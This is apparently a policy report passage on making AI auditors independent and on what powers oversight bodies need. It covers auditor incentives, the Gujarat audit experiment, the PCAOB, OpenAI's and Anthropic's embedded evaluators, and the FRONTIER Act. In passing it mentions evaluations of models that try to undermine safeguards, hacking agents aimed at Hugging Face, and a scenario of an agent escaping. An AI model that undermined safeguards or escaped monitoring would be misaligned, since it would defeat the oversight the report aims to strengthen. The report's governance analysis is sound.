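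The auditor also needs to know whether people take inconvenient rules seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that reformers should look beyond specific rules to company culture, as thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts. Culture leaves some evidence. An auditor could collect every safety objection from the past year and find out what happened to it. If employees raised 20 serious objections and none led to a delay, a new test or a written answer, the company's approval process is probably a formality. If they raised none, the auditor should ask them in private whether they had nothing to object to or were afraid to speak.

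## What makes a monitoring body independent

An auditor who learns that a company has ignored every safety objection for a year must also be willing and free to publish the finding. People call such an auditor independent, but one contract can make an auditor independent in some ways but not others. For example, an auditor may refuse a company's money and still need its permission to publish.

### Parts that outsiders can check

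Independence is easier to judge as a set of separate questions about who controls what:

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss it before it finishes |
| Payment | Fees, free services, other business with the company, and the share of the auditor's income that comes from one source |
| Scope | Who writes the questions, and whether the auditor can add one halfway through |
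| Access | Who selects the documents and interviewees, and whether the auditor can report a refusal |
| Publication | Who can delay, cut or veto the report, and whether the auditor can tell readers about it |
| Staff | Where they worked before, what shares they own, and how soon they may take a job at the company |

A company needs only one of these powers to keep a finding from the public. If it controls the scope of an audit, it can let the auditor publish freely, because it can exclude any embarrassing subject from the audit. A rating of an auditor's independence should therefore depend mainly on the area where the auditor is least independent. Similarly, an index of safeguards should depend mainly on the weakest safeguard when failure in one defeats the others.

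### When silence pays

Under the auditee-pays model, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. An auditor who hides it keeps the client but risks a penalty if someone finds out. A purely self-interested auditor will report bad news if:

p × F > V

Here p is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty, and V is the value of the client's future business. Suppose $10 million of future business is at stake. The penalty then has to exceed $100 million if the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, but only $20 million if it is 50 per cent.

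An auditing firm can't pay more than it owns, which limits how well large penalties work. A firm with $5 million in assets would gain by hiding the problem even if exposure were certain, unless its staff also risked prison or the loss of their careers. V could also be $30 million instead of $10 million if a bad report about one AI developer led two others to avoid the auditor, which is a serious possibility in a market with only a handful of clients.

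Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money, and a reputation for honesty can attract work. The formula shows only how much an arrangement relies on their honesty. It also applies to unpaid auditors if V includes access. A nonprofit that studies frontier models needs developers to invite it back, and METR has admitted that worry about discouraging invitations affected some of its edits to the Hugging Face report.

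In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid some private consultants for evaluations but that payment did not depend on their findings. That protects the consultants' current fee but not their future work, since the company can still hire somebody else next time.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required many plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

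The researchers worked with the regulator and took 473 plants in the areas around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system that ran for two years, while the others kept the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than plants usually paid.
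- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

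Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the new system as a whole almost certainly caused these changes. But no group of plants got only random assignment, only central payment or only back-checks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one element. The bonus for accuracy began a year later than the rest, but that doesn't isolate its effect either, because all the auditors in the new system became eligible together and had a year's more experience by then. The new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest people, because auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one.

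The basic conflict is the same in AI, since a developer that picks its auditor can also drop it. Gujarat's remedy of assigning auditors at random and rechecking their readings is harder to apply. A technician can measure the same chimney again a few days later and compare both readings with a legal limit, while an AI audit often ends in a judgement, such as whether a safety argument is convincing. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. If there were only five AI developers and four qualified auditors, some with conflicts of interest, random assignment would have few possible pairings to choose from.

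Back-checks also deter less when an audit contains few separate findings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If an AI auditor falsifies only two important judgements, the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. Assuming that every back-check exposes the falsehood, the penalty needed to deter falsification with $10 million of business at stake rises from about $11 million to about $28 million. There would be so few AI audits that a second team could check the main findings of all of them.

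### The American audit regulator

Companies still pay for their own financial audits, and a regulator oversees the auditors. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's procedures at the time, and weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte reported a clean opinion from its review of Andersen.

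Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The act also changed several of the parts of independence:

- Directors who are independent of a company's managers hire the auditor.
- The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge of the audit has to hand over after five years.
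- An audit firm has to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from its own audit team.

Listed companies in the United States pay their own auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees those auditors, gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no single audit firm or company can cut its budget.

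PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent among the four largest firms. Inspectors pick many audits for their high risk, so these rates don't represent audits in general. A weak audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But the inspectors did find many failures that a reader of the signed opinion could not have seen.

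It is harder to show that inspection improves audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them with those in countries that refused. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. That fits the incentive condition, since inspection raises the chance of exposure, but the two groups of countries may differ in other ways.

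The regulator has had its own problems with independence. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which allowed it to improve the files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating by its staff on exams. The PCAOB also depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2021, a few months after a change of president, the SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chairman.

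### Who else could pay

Each alternative to payment by the company's managers leaves a different conflict:

| Who pays | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company, through independent directors | Managers can't easily dismiss a critical auditor | Directors also want to protect the company |
| A fund that all developers must pay into | The fee doesn't depend on pleasing one company | Developers will try to influence whoever runs the fund |
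| Government | Developers have no control over the money | Politicians can cut the budget or favour a national champion |
| Donors | Developers have no control over the money | Donors have opinions about AI, and some own shares in AI companies |
| Insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a danger | Insurers care mainly about losses that they cover |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade mortgage investments, and many of those with top grades failed in the crisis. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain investments, but the final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never introduced the system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Gujarat's back-checks and accuracy bonuses answer part of that objection, but only where someone can measure accuracy.

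### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for an extended period with access to its staff and systems. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations:

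| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
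| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI chose all four assessors. In many cases it can also approve each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The assessors also have different kinds of ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint research with OpenAI, which probably makes Apollo's team better at the task but also gives it a working relationship to protect. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has an unusually strong incentive to stay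 on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols do include sections on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

#### Scope

The assignments are useful but narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the training run. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closer in early 2027, in a planned follow-up of about eight weeks that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

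A developer can also narrow a monitor's scope after agreeing to it. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a small outlet, but if its account is right, Apollo may be unable to answer most of the questions in its own announcement.

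#### Access to people and records

The first phase has not provided the promised employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who helped discover the agents on the German wiki. She said that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

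Apollo may interview employees OpenAI has approved, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't discreetly report a problem to the assessors.

Who chooses the interviewees matters a great deal. Suppose 60 people worked on a training run and 6 of them know that a manager ignored a warning. If the assessor interviews 10 at random, it has a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 6. If the company picks the 10, it can leave out all 6.

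OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept it without seeing what was withheld.

#### Publication

Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot remove material just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

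Employees' statements are harder to publish because Apollo needs either independent proof or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If an engineer says that a team skipped a test, and no document shows it, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

#### The company's reasons

Some of these limits protect real secrets. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies fear evaluators could take confidential information to competitors. OpenAI says it designed its protocols, with input from the assessors, to balance access against security and confidentiality. The company told NPR, in a story that Boise State Public Radio carried, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It also said that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time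 and that they may ask to speak to more employees.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A fixed limit, such as 90 days, would keep the repair period from delaying publication indefinitely.

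Confidentiality is a good reason to keep evaluators' computers on the premises and to cut technical details from a report. It is a much weaker reason to let OpenAI choose the interviewees, since the assessors have already agreed to keep secrets and the company checks their reports before publication. A better rule would let assessors choose interviewees from a full staff list and require the company to record its reasons for any objection.

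#### The dismissed employees

Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. The three say OpenAI is retreating from its September promise, and Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

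OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The published terms support the former employees on access but don't show why they lost their jobs. To establish that, someone would need to see what the employees shared, which rule it broke, and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Even if the dismissals were fair, they may make other employees more cautious with the new assessors.

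### Accenture, and an evaluator that takes no fee

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how it builds and deploys models. As described, this access is much broader than what OpenAI's assessors have.

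The audit fee and Accenture's other business with Anthropic are the weak points in its independence. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could therefore lose much more than the audit fee by criticizing Anthropic. Andersen had the same problem with Enron, which paid it more for other services than for the audit.

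A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The signatories compete with firms such as Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in the rule, but the Enron case supports it, because Enron's auditor also sold it consulting services. A large consultancy can, however, supply many staff quickly and survive the loss of one client. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

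METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. That removes the fee from V, but the developers still control access, and METR's terms for publication have varied widely. In 2026 it did three pieces of work at OpenAI within a few months:

| Work | What METR could publish |
|---|---|
| Tests of the GPT-5.6 Sol model, June | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve |
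| Test of internal monitoring with Redwood Research, July and August | A broad summary of a 61-page report, without the right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Its own conclusions, with a statement on whether redactions affected them |

METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could take it into account. Anthropic could review and edit a summary of METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final version. These conditions applied even though METR had no fee to lose, so banning payment would not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Any standard contract should also give the evaluator the right to disclose redactions. Otherwise, readers can't tell a complete report from one with its main finding removed.

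### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also pay in advance and give up control of the money. In 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for an Oversight Board that would review its decisions to remove or keep posts. It added $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the first four co-chairs and selected the other early members with them, but it can't remove a member for an unwelcome decision. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's broader recommendations.

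The board used this freedom in May 2021, when it criticized Facebook for suspending Donald Trump indefinitely, a penalty that the company's rules didn't contain. But Facebook had declined to answer 7 of the board's 46 questions in that case. Later that year, a leak to *The Wall Street Journal* showed that a programme called cross-check gave millions of prominent users special treatment. The board then said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the programme. The members' secure funding and jobs had given them no way to discover what the company left out.

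Meta also controls the most important decisions outside the Oversight Board's scope. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily. An AI developer could copy the board's funding trust and protected terms of office, but an audit body would also need a right to internal records and a say over which development decisions it examines.

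### Scientific panels and governments

Monitoring bodies also need independence from governments, and scientific panels handle this in different ways. Scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but its member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists can reject wording that the underlying report doesn't support.

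Having government delegates accept every sentence of a summary makes it harder for their governments to disown the science afterwards. It also lets governments remove inconvenient material. In 2014 they cut figures from a summary that showed countries' emissions grouped by income. Some feared these figures would affect negotiations over who should reduce emissions. The figures remained in the full report, where far fewer people would read them.

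Government nominees comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but the chair and the writers decide what it contains, so governments don't bargain over the text. This makes the report faster to produce and probably blunter, but it gives governments less reason to feel bound by the conclusions. The British government supplies some of the report's staff, so the writers' freedom depends partly on that government's continued support.

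The United Nations created a third model in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General nominated them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes an annual summary that does not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

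These designs are better suited to assessing published research than to auditing a company. If 195 governments had to approve a finding that a developer broke its own rules, the developer's home government could block it. The three panels also have no right to see a company's private records.

### The costs of independence

Greater independence often means less access. METR can publish what it likes about a Chinese model that it tests without the developer's help, but it cannot see that developer's internal systems. It gained inside access to four American companies after accepting their right to withdraw. As long as access is voluntary, evaluators have to give up some control to get it, and a strict evaluator may lose the work to a more agreeable one. If every serious evaluator insisted on the same terms, developers would find it harder to switch to a more agreeable one, which is a good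 reason for evaluators to negotiate together.

Technical measures could reduce the conflict. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that both evaluators and developers need privacy. A developer that sees the tests in advance can train its model to pass them. CNA reports that the METR and Redwood researchers used devices issued by OpenAI and had an escort on site. Such rules protect the company's secrets, but they could also let a company watch what its evaluators look for. The 2025 paper explores cryptography and secure hardware that would let an evaluator run private tests on a private model. Evaluators would still need interviews to find out why a manager ignored a test result.

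Strict staffing rules can also exclude the people who know most. Suppose 100 people in a country could investigate a frontier model, and 70 of them have worked for a developer in the past three years. A three-year ban on former developer staff would leave only 30. A narrower rule could bar people from auditing a former employer, require them to sell their shares, and make them wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. Changing auditors often can also weaken audits. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, perhaps because new auditors know the business less well.

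A body with guaranteed money, protected members and confidential evidence might also answer to nobody. It could wrongly accuse a developer, work too slowly, or pursue its members' political views, and outsiders would find these failures hard to correct. Separating control over the body from control over its findings can partly address this. A legislature can review the body's budget every five years, and another team can repeat a sample of its audits. A company can publish its reply beside the report and ask a review panel with access to the confidential evidence to correct mistakes. None of these checks requires giving the company, a minister or a donor the power to block a report's publication.

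## What powers a monitoring body needs and what justifies them

Even an independent monitoring body may learn very little if companies can ignore it. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, could not make the company answer all its questions. Legal powers can solve this, but each one also lets the body do more damage when it is wrong, so stronger powers need better reasons and tighter safeguards.

### Six powers, from publishing to stopping

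| Power | Why a body might need it | Main safeguard | A body that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish findings | People can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of | The company can reply, and can sue over false statements | Future of Life Institute, which grades companies without their permission |
| Demand answers | Often only the company knows what it did | Questions must be relevant and leave time to answer | European Commission, under the EU AI Act |
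| Obtain records | Answers can be wrong or incomplete | The company can object in court before it complies | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| Enter premises and interview staff | Records may not show how people really work | A warrant, or a law that limits where inspectors go and why | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants |
| Order corrections | A company may ignore a finding that is expensive to fix | Written reasons and an appeal | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can require airlines to repair a type of aircraft |
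| Stop an activity | Harm may occur before anyone makes a correction | Specific evidence, a short time limit and quick review | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor |

One odd incident report might justify a question, since a mistaken question only wastes some staff time. An order to stop should require specific evidence of serious danger, because a mistaken order could make a developer lose its lead over its rivals. A body that can stop a model also needs the power to read the company's records, or it would have to act on rumours. One body doesn't need all six powers, though. In US aviation, the NTSB can publish findings, ask questions, read records and inspect, but it leaves orders to the FAA.

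A regulator can justify a stop by a company's conduct as well as by faults in its technology. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The people who were supposed to respond to a reactor failure weren't ready, although no failure had occurred. An AI regulator could similarly halt tests at a company that had switched off its monitoring, without having to prove that an agent was about to escape.

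### Reasons for compelling companies

#### Harm to outsiders

AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's decision to test hacking agents. This lack of consent can be a reason for any of the six powers, but an order to stop is justified only where the danger to outsiders is serious.

A regulator that acts before any harm occurs will halt some safe releases by mistake. Suppose it screens 100 planned model releases, one of which would cause a disaster. Its test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. On average it flags 0.9 dangerous models and 4.95 safe ones, so if it halts every release it flags, about 85 per cent of its halts are mistakes.

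A policy that causes some needless halts may still be worthwhile. If the disaster would cost $20 billion and each needless halt costs $200 million, the policy prevents $18 billion of damage on average and wastes about $1 billion. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the policy loses money. The power to stop a model is therefore much easier to justify for catastrophes than for ordinary harms.

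#### Unequal information

Because developers know far more than outsiders about their models, a monitoring body needs the power to ask questions, read records and interview staff. This is a weaker reason to let the body issue orders, since customers, insurers and legislators might act once they had the information.

The main objection is that a body that collects secrets can leak them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier developers, would let companies require auditors to work on site and bar them from copying or removing documents. But it would also let every state's attorney general opt in to receive incident reports, so dozens of offices could hold sensitive information.

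#### Promises that competitors can trust

A company may want to be more careful than competition allows. Suppose two rivals would each accept a three-month delay for testing if the other did the same, but would lose $2 billion in sales by delaying alone. If they don't trust each other's promises, neither will delay. A law that binds both can solve this. Voluntary promises are easy to withdraw, and four leading developers have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

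Some companies say they want such rules. In September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside audits, the first time it had endorsed such a federal mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That fits the argument, but an established company may also welcome costs that new competitors would find harder to afford.

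The size of this barrier depends on how the oversight is designed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. For a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI, $1 million is about 0.1 per cent of that spending, so the fee alone would hardly keep such a developer out. Waiting for government permission could cost a new company far more.

#### Democratic delegation

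Nobody elected METR's staff to decide how much risk the public should accept, though they may know more about AI than any legislator. A legislature can make that decision and delegate its enforcement to an agency. This argument matters most for orders, which override a company's own choices. An exit poll cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters in the midterm elections. The poll shows public concern, but not which powers voters want an agency to have.

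An agency can also become too close to the companies it regulates. The Commerce Department, which would enforce much of the FRONTIER Act, has faced questions about this. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove improper influence. A public log of contacts between officials and companies would make such suspicions easier to check.

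### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one more easily than police can in a criminal case, because a neutral inspection plan may be enough. The Court allows warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun dealing.

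In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. It held that police cannot make hotels hand over guest registers without first giving them a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. AI development has no long history of close regulation either, so a law that let inspectors walk in unannounced might fail in court. A law based on warrants and subpoenas would be safer.

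Congress can't avoid this limit by sending private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules required or encouraged them. It still upheld the tests as reasonable. A compulsory audit with a clear purpose and strict confidentiality could probably be upheld as reasonable too.

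The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, finding that these parts probably compelled the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer would therefore have a weak case against reporting the date of a break-in, but a better one against publishing its opinion on whether a model's benefits justify its dangers.

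The Constitution also restricts private regulators. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working conditions for their competitors. The Court has accepted private bodies that assist an agency when the agency keeps the final decision, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private AI verifier could therefore make recommendations to a regulator, but a law that let it stop a model on its own authority would be much more open to challenge.

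### Laws and proposals in December 2026

The European Union already has strong powers over general-purpose models. In the United States, the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The FRONTIER Act would require outside examination.

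| Instrument | Who is covered | Who examines | What they may see | What follows a bad finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code | The Commission can require fixes or restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 |
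| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal and external auditors | Depends on the company's cooperation | No legal penalty | Signed; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large developers | An outside auditor the company hires | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | The company publishes a redacted report; breaking its own framework can cost up to $1 million a day | Not enacted; under revision |
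| FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers | A licensed verifier the company hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The company must respond within 14 days; the verifier reports imminent catastrophic risk to the government within 72 hours | Not enacted; under revision |

Two California bills from 2025 take other approaches. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification without forcing them to, but a victim could have lost compensation because a certifier made a mistake. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by auditors.

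Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists it, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as the kind of state law that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

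| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it deploys |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use |
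| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. But a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion, sell nothing and stay there. It wouldn't need a safety framework or an auditor, and if it kept its models in house, it wouldn't have to publish reports on them either.

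The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't close this gap or respond if better training methods made smaller models dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 framework largely avoids the revenue problem. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

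#### Licensed verifiers

The auditor would check whether a company followed its safety framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough.

To get a licence, a verifier would submit its testing methods, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for prescribing corrections and its plan for keeping up with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it adequately. This exception rewards verifiers for finding problems, but also for protecting themselves with long lists of recommendations.

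Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this system uses the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of private specialists. But developers choose their verifiers, so competition could also favour the most lenient one. The threat of losing a licence is almost the only deterrent to leniency, because the bill shields licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those killed, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and a careless verifier would owe nothing for $5 billion of property damage.

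The standard that verifiers would apply is also a problem. Under it, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose model A has expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $60 billion, while model B has benefits of $10 billion and losses of $12 billion. A passes and B fails, although A's expected losses are five times as large. Much of A's benefit might also go to its developer and customers, while other people bear the losses.

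After a bad assessment, a developer would have to describe its response, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The developer would not automatically have to change anything. Commerce could require some corrections through regulations, but the bill does not specify when.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of at most 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without advance warning if there was no time to give it. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings.

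A company that broke an order could face a civil penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them. If the developer had already published the weights, people with no connection to it could keep using their copies.

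Among federal officials, only the Secretary could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the President could not. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but a Secretary who was too hesitant to act, or too friendly with a company, could leave a dangerous model running.

#### Who else could decide

Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, as Baker Botts explains. The judge would independently review the request before the company suffered any loss. Courts can act within days in urgent cases, but the judge would then have to assess technical evidence very quickly.

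Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, would give the government a much larger role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, under which AI companies would need a public charter and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. This would give elected officials direct control but also favour companies with good lobbyists. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet say how many businesses it would affect.

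*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents a plan between these positions. The plan combines outside checks with government oversight, civil penalties and emergency powers, and lets states adopt stronger rules.

#### The effect on state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

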